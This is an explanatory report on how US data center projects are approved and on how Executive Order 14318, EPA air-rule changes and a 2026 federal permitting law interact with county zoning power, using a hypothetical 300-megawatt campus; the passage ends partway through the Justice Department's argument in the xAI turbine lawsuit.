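# Federal fast-tracking of data center permits and the durability of local control

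## Who has to approve a data center, and who can refuse it

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Companies have built them for decades to store files and carry internet traffic, and many of the largest new ones train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The computing capacity available for that work is called *compute*. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which directs federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. Most state governments want data centers too, and thirty-eight states offer some form of tax incentive, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. But a growing number of counties and towns have refused them.

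No single office in the United States licenses a data center, so the developer collects approvals one at a time from local boards, state agencies, federal agencies and utilities. Some of these approvals are close to formalities, but others are *veto points*, where one body can stop the project. *Local leverage* is the power of a county, city or township to refuse a data center, delay it or set conditions on it. Most of that power comes from just one of these approvals.

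Local approval also matters to people who want AI development slowed, or at least supervised. Training a large model requires data centers, and *The "Backslash Backlash"* (2026), an article from the National Association of Counties (NACo), points out that data centers in the United States are built in counties. Local boards are among the few public bodies in the country that have considered part of the AI buildout and voted against it. Some opponents want those votes to reject more than the buildings. An opinion column in The Blaze, *Big Tech colonization is real*, describes zoning as a way to also say no to "the entire agenda of unaccountable technocracy", though that is a lot to expect of a zoning hearing. NACo also cites a May 2026 Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans did not want a data center near them, but a person can hold that view without objecting to AI.

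### A 300-megawatt campus, step by step

In this hypothetical example, a developer wants to put a 300-megawatt campus on private farmland in a rural county. Running around the clock, it would use about as much electricity as 220,000 homes. The rules are mostly Virginia's, because the state has the densest cluster of data centers in the world and its legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), examined the approval process in detail in a 2024 study.

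| Step | Who decides | Level | Room to refuse | Does the public get a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site control | The landowner | Private | Complete | No |
| Rezoning or special-use permit | Usually the elected county board or city council | Local | Wide for a rezoning; varies by state for a permit | Yes, normally at a hearing |
| Site plan | Usually planning staff or a planning board | Local | Small, if the project meets written standards | Little or none |
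| Water and sewer service | Local utility; state agency for withdrawals | Local and state | Depends on capacity | Varies |
| Air permit | State environmental agency, under federal law | State | Small, if emissions stay within limits | Usually through written comments |
| Wetlands permit, if needed | Army Corps of Engineers, often jointly with the state | Federal and state | Small for minor impacts, larger for big ones | Only for bigger impacts, as a rule |
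| Grid connection | Utility and regional grid operator, under state and federal regulators | State and federal | Can delay; seldom can refuse | At regulators' proceedings |
| Tax agreement | State development agency; county for its own taxes | State and local | Wide | On local tax rates; seldom on the state agreement |

Several of these approvals run at the same time, and it makes sense for a developer to talk to the electric utility first. The local steps alone can still take years. For Maryland, Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) puts rezoning at 12 to 24 months, the preliminary plan at 12 to 18, the site plan at 6 to 9, engineering plans at 6 to 9, and grading and building permits together at 3 to 5. Done one after another, these steps would take 39 to 65 months.

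**Site control.** The developer needs to own the farm or at least have a claim on it. It commonly buys an option, which is a right to purchase the land at an agreed price within an agreed time, and completes the sale only if the project is approved. The farmer can turn down the offer for any reason. The neighbors have no say in the sale, and often learn of the project only when the developer files its first application.

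**Rezoning.** A zoning ordinance divides a county into zones and lists what an owner may build in each. According to JLARC, an ordinance can permit a use by right, permit it with special approval, or prohibit it. An agricultural zone would normally prohibit an industrial campus, so the developer has to ask the county to move the land into a different zone. In Virginia, rezoning requires a public hearing and a vote of the elected board of supervisors. Because the campus would draw more than 100 megawatts from a utility, the Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) also obliges the county to require a site assessment before it approves anything.

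Rezoning is the strongest local veto point because it is a legislative act, meaning the board is changing the rules rather than checking whether a project complies with them. In North Carolina, the board may weigh politics and community priorities, hear from anyone who shows up, and decide what it thinks best, according to Lovelady's *Types of Development Decisions*. Opponents of the decision can sue, but judges defer heavily to local legislators on the substance. Virginia courts similarly presume such decisions reasonable and valid, according to Albemarle County's summary of the state's land-use law.

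County boards have used this power to reject data centers. In July 2026 the commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, voted 5-2 against rezoning land for a very large data center (Diaz, *Forsyth Commission votes down Rural Hall data center proposal*, 2026). The next month the supervisors of Pinal County, Arizona, rejected another proposal 4-1 (Graziano, *Arizona county rejects proposed La Osa data center*, 2026). Boards can also vote for a project despite loud objections, as the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, did in spring 2026 when they unanimously advanced a 40,000-acre project. A board can also attach conditions to its approval, such as lower buildings or a wider strip of empty land along the property line.

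Lovelady notes that a rezoning decision has to rest on land-use considerations, such as noise, traffic and the loss of farmland. A belief that AI companies are moving too fast probably does not qualify, so a board member who votes no for that reason would also need a land-use reason. A refusal also covers only the application under review. Commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, voted 5-1 in July 2026 to deny a data center called Project Tango, but an earlier approval for more than two million square feet of data center and warehouse space on the same site remained in effect, as Hoffman reported in *Palm Beach County commissioners reject Project Tango* (2026).

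**Special-use permit.** Some ordinances allow a data center in a zone only if the county grants a permit for that project. How much power this gives the county depends on the state. Virginia treats the permit as a legislative decision, which gives the county broad discretion. North Carolina requires a hearing similar to a trial, where witnesses testify under oath and the board must decide on the evidence. If the developer shows that the project meets the standards and the neighbors bring only general fears, the board must grant the permit, no matter how many people object. Residents who would have had a good chance of stopping a project at a rezoning hearing might need to hire a traffic engineer and an appraiser to oppose a permit in North Carolina.

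If the ordinance already allows data centers by right, there is no vote. Parts of Loudoun County, Virginia, worked this way until March 2025, when the supervisors ended by-right approval. Before that, staff reviewed projects in those areas without a public hearing, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. A county's leverage therefore depends a good deal on the ordinance it has in place when a developer arrives. AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits*, a guide for local governments, urges them to prohibit data centers except by permit, so that they can still set terms or refuse.

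**Site plan.** Once the zoning is settled, the developer submits drawings of the buildings, drainage, lighting, landscaping and fire access. Staff check them against written standards and can send them back for corrections, which takes time. If the plans comply, the developer is normally entitled to approval, so a county cannot easily use this step to undo a rezoning it regrets.

**Water and sewer.** Most Virginia data centers buy water from a local utility, and the state regulates how much the utility takes from rivers and aquifers. Only two data centers held their own withdrawal permits at the time of JLARC's review. Most buildings used no more water than a large office building, about 6.7 million gallons a year, but one used 243 million. A utility without spare capacity can delay a data center until someone pays for an expansion. JLARC found that local officials were unsure whether Virginia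 law let them consider water use when voting on a rezoning, and it recommended that the legislature settle the question.

**Air permit.** The campus will need backup generators, nearly always diesel in Virginia, where the average site has permits for 54 of them. It needs a permit from the state's Department of Environmental Quality if it could emit more than 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, as data centers with diesel generators usually could. The county has no vote on this permit. Neighbors can generally comment, but only on emissions, because the agency has no authority to consider whether the campus belongs there. In August 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency was finalizing a rule that would let each state decide whether to take public comment on smaller sources of pollution, as Rives reported in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* (2026).

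**Wetlands permit.** If construction would fill a stream or wetland on the farm, the developer needs a permit from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers under the Clean Water Act. For small impacts, the developer can use a nationwide permit, which Mitchell Williams' *Nationwide Permits/Clean Water Act* (2026) describes as standing permission for any activity that fits its terms. The relevant nationwide permit now names data centers. It still covers only losses of up to half an acre, and the developer must notify the Corps before starting, according to Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026). Larger losses need an individual permit, which the Corps considers case by case.

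If the farm is dry, or the developer can build around the wet parts, this step is unnecessary. The entire campus may then need no permit from the federal government. JLARC points out that even the federal duty to consider damage to historic sites applies to a private development only when it needs a federal permit.

**Grid connection.** The utility and the regional grid operator study whether the network can carry another 300 megawatts, and the developer makes financial commitments in return for the power. Virginia's utilities have a legal obligation to serve customers in their territory, so they are more likely to make a developer wait several years than to refuse a connection. State regulators oversee the rates. The Regulatory Review notes that energy commissions in some states also control where large users may connect, which gives them a say over location similar to zoning.

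A developer doesn't need a tax agreement to build a data center, but may well choose between sites in two states based on the tax breaks available. In Virginia, a state agency signs the agreements that exempt data center equipment from sales tax, while counties set their own property tax rates. JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, found that some localities had deeply cut their tax on computer equipment to attract the industry. County boards have a financial incentive to approve data centers, which supply almost half of Loudoun County's property tax revenue.

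### Where a county gets the power to refuse

A county's authority over the farm comes from its state. The federal Constitution divides power between Washington and the states and does not mention local governments, as *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court held that a state may change or withdraw a municipality's powers "at its pleasure".

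States give local governments different amounts of power. Under Dillon's Rule, a local government has only the powers that the legislature expressly granted, those fairly implied by the grant, and those indispensable to the local government's purposes. Courts resolve doubts about whether a power exists against the local government. Tennessee is a Dillon's Rule state, and its counties have no inherent power over land use, according to the University of Tennessee's *County Powers Act & Land Use Controls*. Most states have adopted some form of home rule, which allows local governments to act without first getting the legislature's permission. In the most common form, the legislature can still override any local law.

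Local authority over land use therefore varies by state. Counties have some land-use authority in 41 states, according to NACo's *Land Use Preemption in 2025*. In Pennsylvania, townships and boroughs control zoning, according to Franklin County's *Data Center Ordinance* page, so a developer there would take the 300-megawatt campus to a township board. In Texas, McLennan County commissioners turned down a petition for an agricultural district in August 2026 partly because, they said, they lack zoning power, as Delahunty reported in *McLennan County denies petition to create agricultural development district* (2026).

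State law also determines whether a county can impose a *moratorium*, a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications, usually while officials write new rules. Counties in Georgia have imposed them on data centers. Loudoun County tells its residents that it cannot impose one, because Virginia law requires it to consider each application on its merits.

*Preemption* is the legal term for a higher government's law displacing a lower government's law on the same matter. Legislatures do this routinely. In 2025, NACo tracked 511 bills that would have preempted some part of county land-use authority, most often over housing, and about 27% became law. Home rule did not visibly protect counties, since these bills passed somewhat more often in home rule states than in Dillon's Rule states.

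This is why a state legislature threatens local control more than a presidential order does. At 300 megawatts, the invented campus clears the 100-megawatt threshold in Executive Order 14318, so federal agencies would speed up any reviews it needed from them. The county board would still hold its hearing and could still vote no because, as MultiState reads it, the order does not displace state permitting, zoning or energy regulation. If the farm were in West Virginia, there would be no rezoning hearing or vote, because a 2025 state statute preempts local zoning for data centers with an electrical load of at least 90 megawatts.

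West Virginia was the only state to have gone that far by July 2026, according to the American Planning Association's *State Limits on Local Zoning* (2026). New Hampshire was considering a similar bill, Pennsylvania legislators had removed the limits on local zoning from theirs, and Florida had passed a law that protects local zoning of data centers. The threat to local control is therefore mostly potential for now, but legislatures have often limited local zoning of other unpopular projects. Twenty-seven states limit it for large renewable energy facilities, and 21 of those preempt it above a set generating capacity, much as West Virginia did for data centers.

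## The July 2025 order and faster federal review

Unlike West Virginia's statute, Executive Order 14318 applies only to federal agencies, because the president has no authority over county boards. It can therefore speed up a data center only where the project needs a federal decision, such as a wetlands permit, a loan or the use of federal land. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose permit is late cannot sue the agency for ignoring the order.

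### Which projects qualify

President Trump signed the order on July 23, 2025. The text, in the Trump administration's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work, such as training models or running them. Faster federal treatment goes to a *Qualifying Project*, which is a data center or supporting project that meets any one of four tests:

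- the sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
- the project adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load;
- the project protects national security; or
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Most of this list is redundant for data centers, because a facility must need more than 100 megawatts to count as a data center project and so always passes the second test. A 60-megawatt data center does not meet the definition, whatever its cost. The other tests matter for supporting projects, which include transmission lines, gas pipelines and chip factories. A $600 million transformer factory could qualify even if it used very little electricity. The order's list of power equipment covers gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal, but does not mention wind or solar.

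The order also revoked Executive Order 14141, which President Biden had signed six days before he left office. Biden's order offered federal sites to AI developers who brought new clean power. Trump's order still offers federal land but drops the clean-power condition. It also directs the Commerce Department to organize financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, for Qualifying Projects.

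### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their own major actions. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Adoption of a United States Coast Guard Categorical Exclusion* (2026) sets out three levels of review. An environmental impact statement is a detailed analysis of an action with significant effects. An environmental assessment is a shorter document that an agency uses to decide whether it needs the full statement. A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions that, in the agency's judgment, normally have no significant effect, so the agency prepares neither document.

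NEPA seldom applies to a data center on private land because it covers only what federal agencies do. Construction by a company on its own land with its own money is not a federal action, and neither is a county rezoning or an air permit from Virginia's environmental agency. NEPA becomes relevant when the company seeks federal approval or funding, such as an individual wetlands permit or a large federal loan. The agency must then study the harm, but it may still approve the project.

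The order tries to shrink this already small role in two ways, the first of which is to expand the use of categorical exclusions. Agencies had ten days to identify existing exclusions that could help Qualifying Projects, and the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, was to coordinate new ones. Congress had already amended NEPA in 2023 to let one agency adopt another's exclusions. In guidance issued in April 2026, CEQ (2026) reminded agencies that NEPA does not require them to ask for public comment when they create an exclusion. CEQ also discouraged them from asking for comment when they adopt another agency's exclusion, according to the law firm summary in Greenberg Traurig's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions*.

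Agencies have used this freedom a lot. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) counts 195 exclusions adopted since the administration began, though that total covers every subject and not only data centers. Several could help with a data center's power supply:

- In February 2026 the Energy Department created an exclusion for building and operating advanced nuclear reactors, as the National Law Review (2026) reported. The Army adopted it in September, according to the Department of Energy's *Department of the Army Notice of Adoption of DOE CX B5.26* (2026).
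- In June the Energy Department borrowed an exclusion for power lines from the Department of Agriculture. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Adoption of U.S. Department of Agriculture Categorical Exclusions* (2026) allows lines below 69 kilovolts at any length, lines below 230 kilovolts up to 25 miles, and bigger lines up to three miles. The bigger lines cannot be for connecting major new power plants to the transmission system.
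- In July it borrowed the Coast Guard's exclusion for new construction on developed land. The department's examples include battery factories and new facilities next to power plants.

None of these exclusions mentions data centers, and the Coast Guard one would rarely fit a large campus. It requires a site that is already heavily developed, or one that was previously disturbed and is in a developed area. The building has to match the scale of others nearby, comply substantially with local planning and zoning standards, and not bring many more vehicles. If a county has refused to rezone the land, the developer probably cannot use this exclusion.

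The second change makes federal funding less likely to trigger NEPA review. Under NEPA, a loan or grant is not a major federal action if the agency lacks enough control over how the recipient uses it. The order presumes that an agency lacks that control whenever its money covers less than half of a project's cost. If an agency lent $1.9 billion toward a $4 billion campus, the loan would presumably need no NEPA review.

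That presumption may not be very secure. The 50% figure comes from the order, not from the part of the statute it cites, so a judge could decide that a $1.9 billion lender has substantial control. The Energy Department also still expects to use its new power-line exclusion when it funds grid improvements. This suggests it treats at least some of its funding as subject to NEPA, since it would not otherwise need an exclusion.

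### FAST-41 timetables

FAST-41 is a federal program that sets and publishes permitting timetables for large projects. The Permitting Council, a federal agency, runs the program, which is named after Title 41 of the 2015 Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act. Projects can take part at two levels. A "covered" project gets a full timetable for its federal reviews and permits, and the Council works with the agencies to meet it. A "transparency" project appears on the Council's public dashboard at the executive director's direction, according to the Permitting Council's *FAST-41 Covered Projects*.

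The order lets the director post Qualifying Projects on the dashboard and tells her to move eligible ones to covered status quickly. The Permitting Council already listed data storage and high-performance computing among its eligible sectors in 2024, so this was less of a change than it sounds.

In April 2026, about eight months after the order, the Permitting Council (2026) announced coverage for the first data center, QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5 in Henrico County, Virginia. The campus already had four working buildings, and the developer needed federal permits for two more. It expected to start construction by January 2028.

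In June the program added a 10-gigawatt data center complex in Pike County, Ohio, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). The complex would have its own gas generation and sit on a former Energy Department site and private land nearby. It would use more than 30 times as much power as the 300-megawatt campus in the example.

The Army Corps of Engineers leads the federal permitting for both projects. FAST-41 sets dates for federal decisions without changing the legal standards for them, and it does not require a county to decide anything. Data centers are a small part of the program. Of the 62 projects that joined in fiscal year 2025, 42 were mines, according to the Permitting Council's report to Congress.

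### Endangered species and contaminated land

The Endangered Species Act requires a federal agency to consult wildlife officials before it approves or funds something that could harm a protected species. Normally the agency does this project by project. The order calls for a single "programmatic" consultation covering the next ten years of construction work that data centers have in common. For example, if the officials have already agreed on how to clear land near a protected bat's habitat, the agency would not need to start again at each site.

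This consultation begins only after the Interior and Energy departments have identified sites for data centers under the order's federal-land provisions. A developer on private farmland gets no obvious benefit from it. The order also directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to identify contaminated industrial sites that data centers could reuse, and to revise regulations under several environmental laws, including the Clean Air Act.

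### The 2026 wetlands permit

The order gave the Army 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide wetlands permit. The Army Corps of Engineers reissues these permits every five years and had already proposed the latest round in June 2025.

On January 8, 2026, the Corps added data centers to the examples in Nationwide Permit 39, which covers commercial and institutional developments, instead of creating a separate permit. The new version took effect on March 15, 2026, and runs for five years. *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (Smith, Wortzel and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters had asked the Corps to clarify that the permit covered data centers, and that the Corps did so without changing the permit's scope. Data centers already qualified under earlier versions.

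The half-acre limit and the advance notice to the Corps also stayed in place. As before, the developer can go ahead if the Corps does not respond within 45 days of receiving a complete notice. Sidley reports that the Corps declined some commenters' request for a written response to every notice. The Corps also suggested that its regional permits could provide flexibility on acreage limits where needed.

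The environmental group NRDC objected strongly in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*. It calls the change a new shortcut for data centers and complains that the Corps did not assess their distinct environmental effects. If Smith and colleagues are right about the earlier versions, the shortcut is not new. Hoplamazian similarly writes in *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers* that the Corps let data center developers skip the public notice period, but a developer with a small enough impact could already do that.

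NRDC's complaint about the missing assessment is more persuasive. The half-acre limit applies only to the wetland a developer fills, not the surrounding campus. A thousand-acre data center could use the permit if its roads and buildings destroyed only 0.4 acres of wetland. The Corps does its NEPA review when it issues the nationwide permit, so it would not do a separate one for that campus. The Corps could reply that its job here is to protect the water, and that half an acre of damage is small whatever the developer builds next to it. The dispute is over whether a federal wetlands permit should trigger a review of the whole data center.

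In Virginia the new wording may not matter. When the national permits came out, the consulting firm Wetland Studies and Solutions (2026) noted that the Corps had suspended Nationwide Permit 39 in Virginia and Maryland and replaced it with state programmatic general permits, which rely on the state's own review. A Virginia developer whose project has a small impact would therefore seek the state permit. Elsewhere, states can attach conditions to a nationwide permit through water-quality certifications, and sometimes effectively bar its use. In January 2026, EPA proposed changing the rules for those certifications.

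### The 300-megawatt campus under the order

The 300-megawatt campus is a Qualifying Project, but it may not need any federal permit that the order could speed up, because it would be built on a dry farm with private money. The order does not change the local approvals or the state tax agreement.

| If the campus also needs... | What the order offers | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A small wetlands permit | Nothing new in Virginia; clearer wording in states that use Permit 39 | Half-acre limit and notice to the Corps |
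| An individual wetlands permit | A possible place on the FAST-41 dashboard | The Corps's case-by-case decision |
| A federal loan below half its cost | A presumption that NEPA does not apply | The lender's own conditions |
| An air permit | A direction to EPA to revise its rules | The state agency issues the permit |

Even when the order saves time on a federal permit, the campus can open sooner only if that permit is the last one the developer is waiting for. Suppose the campus needed an individual wetlands permit that would normally take 24 months, and better coordination cut that by a quarter, to 18 months. If the local approvals took 39 months, the low end of Rodgers Consulting's figures for Maryland, and the wetlands review ran alongside them, construction would start no earlier.

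### Congress goes further

An executive order cannot amend NEPA or the Clean Water Act, so supporters of faster permitting also went to Congress. The House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196 on December 18, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). The bill would have changed the standards for NEPA reviews and the rules for challenging them in court, but it then stalled in the Senate.

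Rep. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, proposed a narrower bill that would have let permits for AI data centers and their infrastructure stay in force while opponents challenged the environmental reviews in court. A developer that can keep building during a lawsuit may finish the project before a court rules against it. The House Judiciary Committee was due to take up the bill in March 2026 but postponed it at the last minute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026).

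Rep. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican on the committee, had said he would vote no because "no industry deserves special treatment under the law". He argued that if the regulations were too onerous, Congress should repeal them for everyone. He later wrote that other Republicans were uncomfortable too. A source familiar with the committee's thinking said the delay was procedural, so Massie's objection may not be what stopped the bill.

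Congress then passed a broader law. On September 30, 2026, the Republican chairs and senior Democrats of two Senate committees announced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The 417-page bill included parts of the SPEED Act and many other bills, according to Johnson's critical article, *Senators Revive Permit Reform 'Dirty Deal' with Trump White House* (2026). The Senate passed it 62-33 in November. The House passed it 249-176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor and 11 Republicans against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). Trump signed it on December 3 (Portuondo, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, 2026).

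According to *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026), the Act limits the scope and length of reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act and makes it harder for an administration to revoke a permit. The Act also expands federal authority over where some interstate transmission lines go and includes provisions to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that the Act cuts the time to file a lawsuit over an energy project from five years to 150 days.

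House Democratic leaders said the Act "guts" NEPA and "eliminates judicial review". The second charge seems too strong if opponents still have 150 days to sue, but the cut from five years is a big change for neighbors of a new gas pipeline or power line. They often need to find a lawyer, raise money and read thousands of pages of documents before suing, and five years gave them plenty of time.

The Act is a more serious change than the executive order. A later president could quickly revoke the order, as Trump did with Biden's, but only Congress can repeal the Act. The Act could help data centers most through the pipelines and transmission lines that supply them. The changes Geman lists concern federal reviews, lawsuits, transmission and grid costs, and none would take the rezoning vote away from the county board.

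### How much of the delay is federal?

Ben Schifman, a senior technology fellow at the think tank Institute for Progress, told Hoplamazian that federal permitting tends to constrain data centers less than local zoning, state and municipal permits, grid connections and supply chains do. He saw little or no change in data center permitting overall. Darrell West, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said the administration had not really sped up permitting because most of the permits a data center needs are local.

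West and Schifman make slightly different claims. West is talking about local governments, while several of Schifman's bottlenecks are not local. Even if a county approved every data center, developers would still have to wait for transformers and grid connections. Both spoke before Congress passed the Act, though the Act does not obviously weaken either argument about zoning.

A view from the industry supports them. Staci Pies, a senior vice president at the trade association INCOMPAS, told Hoplamazian that faster permitting does not address the main hurdle for builders. She said it takes longer to work out what benefits a community wants and reach a bargain with it. Developers would also like faster federal permits, so she had little reason to play down their value.

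The main evidence on the other side comes from Emily Domenech, executive director of the Permitting Council. She said that reviewing a data center, its power plant and its transmission line in parallel saves 25% of the time per project, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process*. This figure calls for caution because she runs the program and the first data center joined it only in April 2026. But the saving is plausible for a project that needs several federal approvals, especially if agencies used to handle them one after another.

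The two FAST-41 data centers also show where federal permits could be the main constraint. QTS is adding buildings to a working campus, where the local argument over whether to allow data centers is presumably mostly settled. The Ohio project uses federal land and needs enough new generation to power a large city. For such projects, a faster decision from the Corps might well let construction start sooner. West and Schifman's argument is much stronger for a new campus on private farmland, where the developer may need no approval from the Corps but cannot build without the county's.

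## Power supply, air permits and grid connection

If the county board approves the 300-megawatt campus, the developer still needs electricity, and this is the second main stage at which a project can fail. Utilities seldom refuse a large customer outright, but a wait of several years can end a project just as a no vote can, and the county has little control over how long the wait is.

The waits are long partly because utilities had no recent experience of fast growth in demand. *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* (Coleman, 2026) explains that American electricity use barely grew for 20 years and is now rising sharply. A very large data center can use as much power as a city of 100,000 to a million people. Supplying it may take new power plants, transformers and transmission lines, and a line that crosses state borders needs approval from each state. Renewable energy developers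 often wait years for permission to connect a new plant, and abandon more than 80% of their projects before getting it. These figures are for power plants, not data centers, but delays in building plants also limit how much power utilities can promise to data centers.

Some developers therefore build *on-site power*, which is generation at the data center itself. On-site power is "islanded" when it has no connection to the public grid. An islanded campus does not have to wait for a grid connection, but if it burns gas it needs a much stricter air permit than a campus with diesel backup generators, because its turbines run continuously instead of only during tests and outages.

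*New Source Review* is the Clean Air Act program that requires a company to get a permit before it builds a new source of air pollution. State agencies usually run it under federal rules. The strictest requirements apply to "major" sources. In areas that meet federal air standards, a source is major if it could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons for certain listed types of plant, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026). A campus with only backup generators can often stay below 250 tons by accepting a limit on how many hours they run, but this would be much harder for a campus that makes all its own power from gas.

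### EPA's changes to air permits

Executive Order 14318 directed EPA to revise its air rules, and the agency has used both guidance and proposed rules. Guidance explains how EPA reads existing law, and the agency can change it quickly. A proposed rule has no legal force until EPA finalizes it.

| Change | Form | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025: early construction | Guidance | A company could build the shell of a building before getting its permit |
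| May 2026: early construction | Proposed rule | Would write a broader version of this into the regulations |
| May 2026: operating permits | Guidance | EPA and the public can review a draft permit at the same time |
| July 2026: minor sources | Proposed rule | Would let states drop public notice for smaller sources |
| July 2026: islanded power plants | Guidance | Exempts them from the Acid Rain Program |

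**Building before the permit.** The Clean Air Act bars construction of a major source of air pollution without a permit. EPA's regulations traditionally counted foundations and underground pipes for polluting equipment as construction. In 2020 the agency adopted a narrower reading, under which only work on the polluting equipment itself counted. In September 2025 it applied this reading and concluded that a company could put up the core and shell of a building that would later house such equipment before getting a permit, according to the law firm summary in Perkins Coie's *Accelerating AI Infrastructure*.

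EPA's May 2026 proposal would put this approach into the regulations. While waiting for a permit, companies could clear and grade land, pour foundations, build offices, and lay electrical and water lines. They could also put up walls and roofs, as long as these had no features made specifically for polluting equipment. They could not install the equipment itself, such as backup diesel generators. According to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026), state and local permitting agencies would decide unclear cases individually. EPA took comments until June 29.

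Under the proposal, the developer of the 300-megawatt campus could start work on the farm while the state was still reviewing the air permit for the turbines. The proposal changes only the federal air rules, so the developer would first need the county to rezone the farm and issue grading and building permits. The county could still block the work by refusing to rezone.

The risk is to the neighbors and the state agency. Suppose the developer has spent $300 million on foundations and building shells by the time the agency asks for comments on the turbines. The agency can still refuse, but refusing would now leave a half-built data center on former farmland, lead to layoffs, and deprive the county of tax revenue it may already be counting on. Officials may therefore be less willing to refuse than they would have been before construction began.

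EPA has anticipated this objection. In the proposal, it warns companies that they would build at their own economic risk and that early work will not influence the permit decision. For instance, a developer could not argue that the money it has already spent on the site makes a cleaner turbine too expensive. EPA also points out that its emission standards would not change, so the turbines would have to meet the same limits even if the developer poured the concrete before getting the permit.

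This is a good answer to the worry about dirtier air, but it does not fully answer the worry about location. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and ten other groups point out that, in an area that fails federal air standards, the Act requires the permitting agency to compare alternative sites and sizes for a major source. The agency must also find that the benefits significantly outweigh the environmental and social costs of building there. The comparison means much less if the developer has already started building at its preferred site.

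So in those areas, deciding on an air permit for a large gas plant includes deciding whether the plant belongs there. JLARC found that the state agency could not consider that question for the usual Virginia permit. In places with cleaner air, the Act still lets the public propose alternatives before the agency decides. But agencies seldom refuse a permit that meets the limits, so early construction probably weakens the neighbors' bargaining position more often than it saves a project from refusal.

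The groups also argue that the proposal is illegal. The Act requires a permit to construct a "major emitting facility", which they take to mean the whole plant. EPA reads the Act as requiring a permit only when work begins on parts that will emit pollution. That position is awkward because EPA agrees that a company needs authorization before construction starts, not when the source is nearly complete. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so EPA would have to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one. A developer that relied on the rule would risk a court rejecting it.

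**Reviewing operating permits.** Major sources also need an operating permit, which collects the air rules that apply to them in one document. EPA's May 2026 guidance lets a state send its draft permit to EPA and the public at the same time, which could save weeks or months. The public still has 60 days to petition EPA against the permit, so neighbors lose little from this change.

The July 2026 proposal to let states drop public notice, which EPA was finalizing in August, matters most for data center campuses that take power from the grid and use diesel generators as backup, because their emissions can fall below the threshold for a major source. Developers would still need any permit the state requires, and states could choose to keep public notice.

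When a county rezones land for a data center, residents have already had a hearing. But if the local ordinance allows data centers by right, there may have been none, and neighbors might first learn of the project from the air permit notice. A state that dropped the notice would give them fewer chances to object, though it would not take any power from the county board.

The Acid Rain Program limits power plant emissions that contribute to acid rain. In July 2026 guidance, EPA (2026) concluded that the program does not apply to islanded plants, which are not connected to the grid, because they neither sell electricity nor have to report to the Energy Department as generating units. A plant that later connects to the grid may lose the exemption.

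The savings are probably modest for a gas plant, since the program mainly targets sulfur dioxide and natural gas contains little sulfur. The guidance also leaves New Source Review in place. But it gives developers one more reason to stay off the grid, and state microgrid laws can give them another. The utility cannot block a campus without a grid connection, so the county's zoning vote and the state's air permit become more important.

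### The lawsuit over xAI's turbines

An air permit protects neighbors only if someone enforces the requirement to get one. The main test of that enforcement so far is in Southaven, Mississippi, where Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs gas turbines for its Colossus 2 data center. State regulators told xAI it did not need permits for turbines that would operate for less than a year, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*. The regulators treated the turbines as temporary, mobile equipment.

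The NAACP, a civil rights organization, argues that xAI's turbines are a power plant. It alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed and ran 27 of them without an air permit between August and December 2025. Later counts are higher, and E&E News puts the alleged total at 59 or more. The plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice represents the NAACP, so it has an interest in a high figure. But 5,000 tons is 20 times the 250-ton threshold for a major source, so the plant would qualify even if the estimate were far too high.

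The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters in a *citizen suit*. The NAACP gave notice in February 2026 and sued 60 days later. It wants civil penalties, which would go to the US Treasury, and a court order to stop the unpermitted pollution.

**The Justice Department's theory.** On June 15 the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and then dismiss it. It was not prosecuting xAI itself, and it did not promise to. The argument in the Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) has several steps:

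1. The Act lets the federal government join any citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time".
2. The government would join as a plaintiff, and court rules let a plaintiff withdraw a case before the defendant has answered it.
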